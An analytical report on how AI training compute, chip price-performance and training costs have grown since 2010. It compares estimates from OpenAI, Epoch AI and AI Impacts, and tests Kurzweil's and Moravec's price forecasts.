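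The longer period explains most of the difference from OpenAI's estimate. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Extending the same calculation to February 2022 lengthened it to 5.7 months. OpenAI had stopped measuring just after AlphaGo Zero set a record that stood for years. Alex Lyzhov pointed out in a 2021 analysis, cited by Sevilla and colleagues, that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so growth measured between those two models would appear to have nearly stopped.

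Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was a single trend that slowed after 2017. The second, which they preferred, was that a separate class of very large corporate projects split off in late 2015. Training compute for these projects started at about a hundred times the existing trend and then doubled every ten months, while ordinary models stayed on the existing trend. The evidence for two classes is thin, because the researchers first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. They said they were not confident in the distinction.

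Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with three times as many estimates. It replaced the two classes with a simpler definition, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it appeared. Compute for these models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but the rate fell to about 4.2-fold after 2018. Epoch AI tentatively explains the slowdown by noting that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

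Even in this larger dataset, the estimated growth rate depends on whether the two biggest AlphaGo models are included. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, because most of their compute went to simulating games rather than adjusting the network. Including both lowers estimated growth after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year, because they raise the trend line just before the break and make later growth look slower.

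Epoch AI has also lowered its estimate for AlphaGo Zero. It once counted the model among the first two to exceed 10^23 FLOP, which fits OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold growth. A later list, which runs to September 2025, puts it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, only about 1,400 times the compute used for AlexNet. The newer figure may leave out the simulated games, though Epoch AI does not explain the change there.

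OpenAI's rate holds up fairly well under this revision. Google's 2016 translation system used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 14,000 times as much as AlexNet had four years earlier, which implies a doubling every 3.5 months. The figure for Google's system includes the 32-fold adjustment described above. An adjustment of 10 would give a doubling time of about 4.0 months, and one of 100 would give about 3.1 months. Compute at the frontier therefore seems to have grown about tenfold a year in the early years of deep learning. If OpenAI made a mistake, it would have been to expect that pace to last, though it did not forecast this with any confidence.

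The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of that growth was catching up, since language models started well below the frontier. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year after mid-2020, around when GPT-3 appeared. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, which covers only the five largest, also shows fivefold annual growth since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

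| Estimate | Period | Models | Doubling time | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | 1959–2012 | Selected learning systems | About 2 years | 1.4× |
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012–2017 | Selected large results | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | Milestone models, without the largest | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Late 2015–2022 | Large-scale models | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
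| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010–2024 | All notable models | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2018–2024 | Top 10, without AlphaGo | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Since 2020 | Top 5 language models | 5.2 months | 5× |

Training compute growth of four to five times a year fits most of the period since 2010 reasonably well. Epoch AI checked this by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, to GPT-4's release in March 2023. Fourfold growth gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP and fivefold growth gives 3 × 10^25, compared with an estimated 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. This is only a partial test, because the growth rates came partly from data that include GPT-4. Data from before GPT-3 give annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates put the largest model of March 2023 between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still the right order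 of magnitude.

### The largest known run

As of September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a billion times as much as AlexNet's. Over the nearly 13 years between the two, training compute grew an average of 5.1-fold a year.

The record's fivefold annual growth is better established up to mid-2025 than since. If it had continued, a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP would have been due by December 2026. Developers may have completed larger runs without publishing enough to estimate them. The biggest models may also have stopped growing for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from late 2025, reported Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was short of chips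 and could get similar gains more cheaply from training after the pretraining stage. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP was unlikely before 2027.

### Dividing the growth into chips, speed and time

Epoch AI used the same records to study how developers achieved the growth. It took every model since 2018 that was among the ten largest when it appeared, except those made by further training an existing model. For the remaining 63, it recorded the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the length of the run, and fitted an exponential trend to each of these three quantities.

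| Component | Growth factor | 10th to 90th percentile | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The percentiles come from a bootstrap, a way of testing how much a result depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI drew 500 random samples of models from its list, allowing repeats within a sample, and refitted the trends to each. The ranges for chips and run length overlap considerably, so their order is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes the number of chips as only "likely" the most significant driver. The bootstrap cannot detect an error that affects all the models alike.

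Of the three factors, chip speed has the narrowest range, but it depends on the number format assumed. Epoch AI used each chip's peak speed for the format used in training, or the most likely format if developers had not reported it, so a switch to less precise numbers counts as a faster chip. Speed also rises in jumps as new generations arrive, so a smooth exponential describes it only roughly. Epoch AI also tried a stepped version and found no significant difference in annual growth.

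The three growth factors multiply to about 3.65, less than the 4.17-fold annual growth in compute for the same group of models. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. Some developers disclose the number of chips but not the length of the run, or the reverse, so each trend is based on a somewhat different set of models. For the models with all three figures, Epoch AI multiplied the figures together before fitting a trend and found 4.27-fold annual growth, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17. The log shares are based on the 3.65-fold growth. As shares of the 4.17-fold growth, they would be about 37%, 30% and 24%, with 9% left over.

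Better utilisation may explain some of the gap. Across the few models with usable figures, utilisation trended slightly upward, at about 1.1-fold a year. That trend would account for 7% of the growth, with a 90% interval from zero to 12%.

Changing the selection of models makes a modest difference. When only the five largest models at any time are included, additional chips account for 48% of the growth in training compute, up from 40%. With data from 2017 onwards, chip speed grows 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. Epoch AI found similar overall results for starting years from 2017 to 2019 and for the top five, ten or fifteen models.

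Individual runs vary far more than these tests suggest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10,000 chips for GPT-3 and 25,000 for GPT-4, while xAI used 200,000 for Grok 4. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute rose 68-fold and the number of chips 2.5-fold, so the increase in chips accounts for 22% of the growth in compute on a log scale. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute rose 24-fold and the number of chips eightfold, a share of 66%. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the share is 41%, close to Epoch AI's average of 40%. Three models are limited evidence, but they suggest that the average may hide a recent shift towards larger clusters.

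### How fast runs have lengthened

The growth in training time depends on which models are included. Across all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened by only 1.2-fold a year. One language model from 2010 already trained for 21 days, almost as long as Beam's pretraining in 2026. For 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest at the time, Epoch AI finds growth of 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The 1.53-fold growth in the decomposition covers the ten largest models of any kind since 2018.

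Epoch AI still attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer training runs. The share is probably smaller for the largest language models. If compute grows fivefold a year and run length grows 1.4-fold, longer runs account for 21% of the growth on a log scale. The rest must come from more chips, faster chips or higher utilisation.

### What a count of chips leaves out

None of these components is measured in money. "More chips" corresponds to higher spending, and "faster chips" to cheaper computing, only if the price of a chip stayed the same. In that case, cheaper computing would account for 27% of the growth. If chip prices rose as fast as chip speed, it would account for none. If prices fell, it would account for more than 27%, because a fixed budget would also buy more chips each year.

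Training runs with the same recorded operations, chips and days could therefore have had very different budgets. In 2018 OpenAI judged that willingness to pay mattered most. It may well have been right, but its data could not have shown this because they covered those quantities without a systematic record of prices.

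## Chip prices and sales: how fast computing became cheaper

Estimates of how much more computing a dollar buys each year range from about 15% to nearly 80%. Over a decade, the lower rate gives a fourfold improvement and the higher one more than 300-fold. The estimates differ partly because hardware has improved faster in some periods than in others, and partly because researchers have compared different machines and counted different kinds of operation.

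### Prices before deep learning

In *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compared several estimates of the long-run trend. It concluded that the computing a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, or 1.78-fold a year. Growth since the 1940s had been slower, at tenfold every five to six years measured in instructions and every 7.7 years measured in floating-point operations.

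The long-run series agree well but are not fully independent. Two, by the economist William Nordhaus (2001) and by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber (2014), rely heavily on Moravec's data. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a separate collection of processor prices in 2008 and found tenfold growth every 5.6 years, compared with about five years in the other two. The broad trend therefore doesn't depend on Moravec's data alone.

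The steady acceleration that Kurzweil saw has less support. Nordhaus found that price-performance grew by an average of 55% a year since 1940, but by less than 30% in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% after 1980. He also found that computing became slightly more expensive in the decades before 1940. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data show some improvement in those decades, equivalent to doubling every six years, which is half as fast as Kurzweil's figure for 1910–1950.

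The researcher Ilkka Tuomi objected in 2003 that the historical data did not support Kurzweil's account of accelerating growth. Kurzweil replied that the exponential growth itself was clear. Nordhaus's figures are compatible with both views, since they show strong exponential growth after 1940, though the growth rate fell and later recovered.

### Graphics processors from 2006 to 2023

By 2015 AI Impacts had noticed that recent growth in computing per dollar was much slower than the long-run trend. Its 2017 follow-up, *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, concentrated on GPUs, which by then offered more computing per dollar than ordinary processors, supercomputers or cloud services. It estimated from launch prices and peak 32-bit speeds that the best available performance per dollar was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Archived web pages from Passmark, which runs its own speed tests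 and lists the GPUs with the most performance for their price, gave a similar estimate of tenfold in 12 years.

AI Impacts acknowledged that many chips had no clear launch price and that two benchmarks gave substantially different results for the same machine at different times. The researchers found mistakes mainly by noticing results they found implausible, and warned that any remaining errors would probably favour plausible ones.

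It was unclear whether to project the slow recent rate or the faster historical one. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used both as a range, from a tenfold improvement in four years to a tenfold improvement in 12. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, also found a slowdown, but one that began only in the mid-2010s. Their measure, which accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing, still showed costs falling rapidly.

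Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* used a much larger sample of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 1.33-fold a year. Most of the difference from AI Impacts seems to come from the choice of chips. When Epoch AI kept only the GPUs with the best value in each month, the doubling time lengthened to 2.95 years, so typical GPUs had been catching up with the best-value ones. At that slower rate, speed per dollar grows tenfold in 9.8 years, slightly faster than the fast end of AI Impacts' range.

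For GPUs that researchers had used in machine learning, Epoch AI found a shorter doubling time of 2.07 years. But the sample had only 26 chips, and the estimate's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 3.1 years. Epoch AI suspected that part of the apparent improvement came from AI laboratories gradually choosing better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found almost the same doubling times of 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

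All these studies weight a chip that sold millions of units the same as one that hardly anyone bought. They describe the price-performance of the chips on the market, which can differ a lot from the price-performance AI developers got.

### What the average dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI has since produced a series that weights each chip by its sales. It covers 24 AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese makers. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the combined amount that buyers paid:

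**performance per dollar = Σ(performance of each chip × number sold) ÷ Σ(price of each chip × number sold)**

The result is an average weighted by each chip's share of spending. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, buyers spent 51% of their money on Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs and 20% on the new GB200, which delivered almost twice as much performance per dollar. With the remaining chips included, the average was 1.29, where 1 is the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price.

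Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year in constant dollars (90% interval 1.36 to 1.66), doubling about every 1.7 years. This estimate comes from a trend fitted to only 12 quarters, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year.

During the flat stretch, buyers were moving to the H100, which offered about 27% more performance per dollar than the older A100. That alone would have raised the average, but two other shifts in spending held it down. At the start of 2023, nearly a third of spending went to a mixed group of other chips, including Google's TPUs, that were better value than the H100 on Epoch AI's prices. Their share fell to 13% by the end of the year as H100 sales soared. In 2024, about a tenth of spending went to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia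 made for China because of US export controls. It delivered only about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100.

The jump came with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. These two chips accounted for 20% of spending at the end of 2024 and 79% a year later. A GB300 offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100.

A comparison over a longer period gives a similar growth rate. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100, which went on sale in 2016. Epoch AI puts the GB300's performance at roughly 200 times the P100's, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, that is again an increase of 1.49-fold a year. On a log scale, higher prices account for about a third of the performance gain, and cheaper computing accounts for the rest.

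| Source | Period | Hardware | Years for tenfold gain | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | About 1990–2015 | Computers of all kinds | 4 | 1.78 |
| AI Impacts | 2011–2017 | Best-value GPUs | 10–16 | 1.15–1.26 |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | All GPUs | 8.2 | 1.33 |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | Best-value GPUs | 9.8 | 1.26 |
| Epoch AI | 2010–2023 | GPUs used in machine learning | 7 | 1.39 |
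| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | AI chips, weighted by spending | 5.8 | 1.49 |

The last row uses a different unit from the GPU studies above it, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration. Those studies mostly counted 32-bit operations, which AI developers increasingly avoid.

### Precision, margins and achieved speed

Modern AI chips contain circuits designed to multiply large grids of low-precision numbers. Epoch AI found that the H100 is about 15 times faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, and about 30 times faster with 8-bit integers. Studies that count only 32-bit operations leave out these gains.

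The H100, the standard AI chip, performs about 66 trillion 32-bit operations a second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that is 2.5 billion operations a second per dollar. The GTX 580, the gaming card used to train AlexNet, delivered 3.2 billion per dollar when it went on sale in late 2010 for $499. At 32-bit precision, the H100 therefore provided slightly less computing per dollar in 2025 than a gaming card had 15 years earlier. Gaming cards improved over that period, and by 2023 the best of them, AMD's RX 7900 XTX, provided about 20 times as much 32-bit computing per dollar as the GTX 580.

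Epoch AI's sales-weighted series adjusts for precision by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format. The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, and both come to about 16 × 10^15 bit-operations a second. Using shorter numbers therefore doesn't by itself raise a chip's measured performance, but the measure does include gains from specialised circuits, which explain why a chip can run fifteen times as fast when the numbers are only half as long.

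This matters when combining the series with records of training compute, which count every operation equally regardless of precision. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training on the same H100 can double the operations per dollar, yet the price series would show no change. If many developers made that switch, their operations per dollar grew more than 1.49-fold a year. They can lower precision only a few times, though, because numbers cannot keep getting shorter. Epoch AI finds that chip speed at a constant 16-bit precision has grown 1.36-fold a year, with further gains from new number formats and specialised circuits.

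Epoch AI's chip prices are hard to compare across companies because they reflect what each chip cost its main owner. For Nvidia's GPUs, this is the sale price, which includes Nvidia's high profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for these Epoch AI uses the lower cost of having a manufacturer produce them. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, but an outside customer would probably get much less of this advantage.

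The different treatment of margins has little effect on the growth rate, because Nvidia receives most of the money. Performance per dollar rises 2.8-fold over the whole period for the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately, if the H20 had no sales in the first or last quarter, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips. A substantial change in Nvidia's margin would matter more, because buyers could then get less for their money even though chips had become cheaper to make, or the reverse.

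Finally, every figure so far uses peak speed. Epoch AI gives a range of 20% to 70% for the share of peak that training runs achieve. Newer chips may have more trouble reaching peak, because the speed of machine-learning chips has doubled every 2.3 years while the rate at which they can fetch data from memory has doubled only about every four years. A GB300 running at the 18% utilisation of Reflection's Beam would do less useful work per dollar than an H100 running at 50%, despite its much better specification. Beam is only one model, and other developers may do considerably better on the same hardware. Without a record of utilisation for each generation, it is hard to say how much training runs have actually gained from the Blackwell jump.

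### Dividing the growth in chip sales

In the same sales data, quarterly spending across the whole AI chip market rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a factor of 15.9. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter grew about 40-fold. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for 75% of that growth and cheaper computing for 25%.

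The average conceals a large change in the middle of the period.

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing sold | Log share of cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q2 2024 | 7.1× | 1.06× | 7.6× | 3% |
| Q2 2024 to Q4 2025 | 2.2× | 2.4× | 5.3× | 52% |
| Whole period | 15.9× | 2.5× | 40× | 25% |

Until mid-2024, almost all the growth came from buyers spending more. After that, cheaper computing contributed about half. The arrival of Blackwell chips and a simultaneous slowdown in spending growth contributed about equally to this change. Epoch AI reports a matching slowdown in total computing sold, which grew about sixfold in 2023 and has since grown 2.5-fold a year.

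The 25% share therefore depends on the starting point. It is measured from early 2023, when the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT was beginning and quarterly sales were still tiny. If growth is measured from the last quarter of 2023 instead, cheaper computing accounts for 41% of it. The share might be low again in a future period that begins with Blackwell already dominant, until the next generation arrives.

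The division also covers a different quantity from training compute, because companies use these chips to run finished models and to experiment, as well as for final training runs. The sales data include chips that sit in warehouses or unfinished data centres for months, and the prices exclude servers and networking. Still, the sales figures show that the AI industry as a whole bought much more computing mainly by spending much more, at least until the middle of 2024.

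### Testing Kurzweil's price forecast

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil fitted a formula to twentieth-century machines and used it to project the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy:

**calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)**

This is the double exponential in his theory. For 2012, the inner term is 3.4^1.12, or about 3.94. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives an exponent of 12.6, so $1,000 should have bought about 4 × 10^12 calculations a second.

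At its 2010 launch price, the GTX 580 delivered 3.2 × 10^12 operations a second per $1,000, nearly three times the figure on Kurzweil's curve for that year. The curve therefore held up well for at least a decade after he published it, if measured by the peak speed of the best consumer hardware.

For 2025 the formula gives 5 × 10^16 operations a second per $1,000. By the end of that year the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second, which is equivalent to 1.75 × 10^14 8-bit operations a second per $1,000. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of nearly 300. Using the TPU v6e at Google's own cost would reduce that factor to about 110. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would reduce either figure by a factor of just under two.

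Kurzweil's forecast comes closest when compared with a consumer card doing 4-bit integer operations. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs about ten times as many of these per dollar as the RX 7900 XTX does 32-bit operations. That is roughly 7 × 10^14 operations per second per $1,000 in 2023. Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 for that year, which is still about 16 times too high.

Low precision is a fair basis for the test because Kurzweil assumed it. He expected the simple calculations of neural networks to dominate after 2000 and to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's calculations. On the H100, 8-bit arithmetic has a 30-fold advantage over 32-bit arithmetic, which suggests that he was right to expect simple calculations to be cheaper but somewhat overestimated the difference.

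His larger mistake was expecting growth to keep accelerating. The formula rises 44,000-fold from 2010 to 2025, slightly more than doubling every year. Operations per dollar rose only about 55-fold from the GTX 580 to the average AI chip of late 2025, or 1.3-fold a year, partly because chips moved to numbers with fewer bits. The comparison is rough because it covers different types of chip, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

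He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain by around 2023. At the end of 2025, the required 2 × 10^16 calculations a second cost about $114,000 in chips alone, even at 8-bit precision. If performance per dollar continues to grow 1.49-fold a year, the price will fall to $1,000 in about 2037, more than a decade later than he expected. The growth rates at the ends of Epoch AI's interval give dates of 2035 and 2041.

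*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an online essay, extends Kurzweil's chart to 2023 and argues that his trend has continued with essentially no slowdown. It also argues that estimates of a two- to three-year doubling time are a poor guide to the future. Kurzweil published his own updated chart in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and said that year that the computing available at a given cost had grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939.

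That total implies an average doubling time of about 18 months, which is impressive evidence for the price claim over 85 years. But an average over so long a period cannot show whether growth sped up or slowed down towards the end. The scale of the charts also makes such changes hard to see. Kurzweil's formula rises by nearly 22 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2025, so a 300-fold error takes up only about a ninth of the height of the graph. A reader could reasonably conclude from such a chart that the trend had held, although an error of that size would matter to someone planning a purchase.

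### Testing Moravec's price forecast

Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, before 2030. If one 8-bit operation counts as an instruction, the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips passed this level in early 2025. With 16-bit operations, it was still slightly below the target at the end of that year. The best gaming card of 2023 reached about two thirds of the target with 32-bit operations, and the RTX 4090 exceeded it several times over with 4-bit operations.

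This calculation is generous. Moravec was thinking of a complete home computer, whereas these figures cover only the chip at its peak speed, and the GPU costs $26,000, so $1,000 would not buy one. Arithmetic on large grids of numbers is also a narrower ability than running any program at that speed. On the other hand, Moravec included the work of Deep Blue's specialised chess chips when he rated that machine, and $1,000 in 1998 was worth about twice as much as in 2025. On balance, his forecast seems to have been roughly right, and possibly a few years early.

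Moravec's forecast did better than Kurzweil's largely because it required less progress. His estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times lower. His deadline also left room for progress to be much slower than he expected. Going from the 500 MIPS of a good personal computer in 1998 to 100 million MIPS in 2030 takes a doubling about every 1.8 years, and Moravec thought in 1998 that computers were doubling in speed every year.

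### Rental and memory prices since late 2025

Both forecasts concern long trends, and neither rules out a year or two in which computing becomes more expensive, as it did in 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 participants in the rental market, reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The chip had already been on sale for years, and the increase offset about ten months of improvement at 1.49-fold a year.

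Rental prices kept rising into the autumn. The cloud provider Nebius announced increases of 17% to 21%, effective 1 October, for rentals without a long contract, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Its H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour and its newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, making the B300 2.1 times as expensive to rent as the H100. If the B300 matches the 16-bit speed of the closely related GB300, it is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 and provides less than 10% more computing per dollar for training at that precision. The advantage appears much larger at purchase prices.

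Reported rental prices also depend heavily on the source. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed deals, which stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, with the median advertised price of $3.53. Large customers with long contracts probably pay less than either.

Memory prices rose far more than chip rental prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from the market analyst Counterpoint Research on DRAM, the working memory computers use to run programs. Worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, although manufacturers shipped only about 4% more memory, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. The price of a standard memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026.

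TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that the large cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory and flash storage taking 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These figures imply that spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 10% in 2027. The 2027 figure is a forecast and could easily be wrong, but it shows how a rapid rise in spending could add little computing.

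Almost none of this appears in the price-performance series. Epoch AI's data end in 2025 and give every chip except the H100 a single price before adjusting for inflation, so they would not capture later increases. The series also excludes most of a server's memory. Its 1.49-fold rate, which Epoch AI still showed on its dashboard in November 2026, describes the years before the price rises.

The rental market may already be weakening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported in late November 2026 that a surplus of unsold servers had appeared within weeks, pushing rental rates down.

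## Cost estimates: how much of the growth was paid for

Chip prices show what computing cost across the market, but not what a developer spent on a particular model. Companies rarely disclose that spending, so researchers estimate it from the type and number of chips, the length of the training run and whatever prices they can find.

### Reconstructing the cost of GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues published what is still the most complete study of training costs in 2024. They collected 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of hardware. They estimated what it would cost to buy the hardware for a training run, how much hardware value and energy the run used up, and what it would cost to rent the same chips. GPT-4 is a useful example of how these estimates relate to each other, although OpenAI has not confirmed the details of the training cluster and the arithmetic here is approximate.

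OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, which cost around $15,000 each in 2020. Servers and networking bring the total to about $30,600 per chip, or $770 million for the cluster. Cottier and colleagues estimate the purchase cost at $800 million.

Most of that value outlasted the run. The researchers' depreciation rate is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, counted from when a chip first reaches customers, about August 2020 for the A100. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If the run took about three months, it began 21 months after the chips became available, when they were worth 57% of their original price, or about $455 million. The amortised cost is then roughly

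**value at the start × length of run in years × 0.14 × ln 10**

The last two terms multiply to 0.32, so a cluster loses about 32% of its value in a year of training. When developers do not disclose the length of a run, the researchers estimate it from the compute. A cluster of 25,000 A100s running at a third of peak speed would take about 94 days to perform GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations and would lose about $38 million in value over that time.

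The researchers estimate energy cost by multiplying the hardware's maximum power by the fraction it typically draws (75% for GPUs), an allowance for cooling, the hours of use and the industrial price of electricity. Energy averages 9% of the total cost across the models they studied. Adding that share brings the estimate for GPT-4 to about $41 million, close to their figure of $40 million. The estimate excludes the roughly $345 million of value that the chips lost before training began, so a developer who trains on older hardware appears to spend less.

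The rental estimate is simpler because it multiplies chip-hours by a cloud provider's hourly price. Cottier and colleagues use the price for a three-year commitment because they found that providers' private quotes could be well below their public rates. The rental estimates are still about twice the amortised ones on average, partly because rental prices include the provider's profit.

Only two models had independently reported costs against which to check the estimates. For OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, Meta's training log gives $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or just under $2 million. The rental estimate is $1.5 million and the amortised estimate is $0.7 million. For BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained the same year, the project's grant and the final run's share of the project's energy use imply a cost of about $1.2 million. The rental estimate is $2 million and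 the amortised estimate is $0.8 million. The amortised estimate was too low for both models, by a factor of about 1.5 for BLOOM and nearly 3 for OPT-175B.

Errors of this size are within the range Cottier and colleagues expected. They put the true amortised cost of a GPU-trained model between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate, with 90% confidence. If every estimate were off by the same factor, the growth rate would not change.

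### How fast costs have grown

Ben Cottier's first study of training costs, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), covered 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and found that the cost of a final training run had grown about 3.1-fold a year. For most systems, it estimated cost by dividing training compute by the average price-performance of GPUs on the publication date, rather than using the price of the actual chips. It assumed that every developer achieved 35% of peak speed and replaced its hardware after two years.

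Cottier pointed out that subtracting the trend in price-performance from the trend in compute gives nearly the same growth rate in cost, without estimating the cost of any single run. A spending share calculated from the estimated growth rate would therefore only repeat the assumption about prices. For 25 especially large systems, the same method gave growth of only 1.6-fold a year, largely because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero had such high estimated costs early in the period.

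The 2024 study used prices for the chips that developers had trained on, where those prices were available. It covered models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that were among the ten largest by compute when they appeared.

| Cost measure | Estimates | Growth factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4 | 2.0–2.9 |
| The same, without Google's chips | 22 | 3.0 | 2.4–3.7 |
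| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5 | 2.1–3.1 |
| Hardware purchase | 40 | 2.5 | 2.1–3.0 |

The 2.4-fold rate is fairly robust to changes in the assumptions. Assuming faster or slower depreciation, or different purchase dates for the chips, changed the estimated costs by 10–15% on average but barely affected their growth. Selecting the top three, five or twenty models instead of the top ten gave similar results.

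OpenAI provides a rough outside check on the purchase costs. In 2018 it believed that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars. To reach $800 million for GPT-4, released almost five years later, the cost had to grow between 2.5-fold and 4-fold a year, depending on whether it started nearer $9 million or $1 million.

Google's chips affect the estimate of cost growth most. Google does not sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate of a TPU's cost from the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia GPU, scaled to the TPU's performance, and a high estimate from the price of a comparable GPU. For the TPU v4 of 2021, these were about $2,200 and $12,100. They used the geometric mean, which was about $5,000 for every generation. Leaving out TPU-trained models raises estimated cost growth from 2.4-fold to 3.0-fold a year (the study's text has 2.9-fold),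 and the remaining models fit a steady exponential better.

Published figures from this work differ slightly. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of an earlier version, gives 45 models and 2.6-fold growth a year in rental costs. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives the same 2.4-fold annual growth in amortised costs, although doubling every eight months implies 2.8-fold.

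A more important discrepancy is that Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, without giving a period, method or set of models for the figure. The dashboard's compute trend starts in 2020, and the cost figure may cover the same years. Epoch AI's list of costs for individual runs now extends to Grok 4 but still gives the 2.4-fold rate. On that list, GPT-3 cost $2 million in 2020 and Grok 4 cost $500 million in 2025, which is growth of 2.9-fold a year.

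The 3.5-fold figure may have come from a calculation like Cottier's in 2023. Dividing growth in compute by the improvement in price-performance, as *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* does, gives almost the same number. If the figure was calculated this way, it is not independent evidence of what developers spent.

### Spending's share of the growth

Spending's share of the growth in compute, in log terms, is the log of the growth rate for cost divided by the log of the growth rate for compute. With 2.4-fold growth in cost and the 4.2-fold growth in compute that Epoch AI found for frontier models after 2018, the share is ln 2.4 ÷ ln 4.2, or 61%. With the dashboard's figures of 3.5-fold for cost and fivefold for compute, it is 78%.

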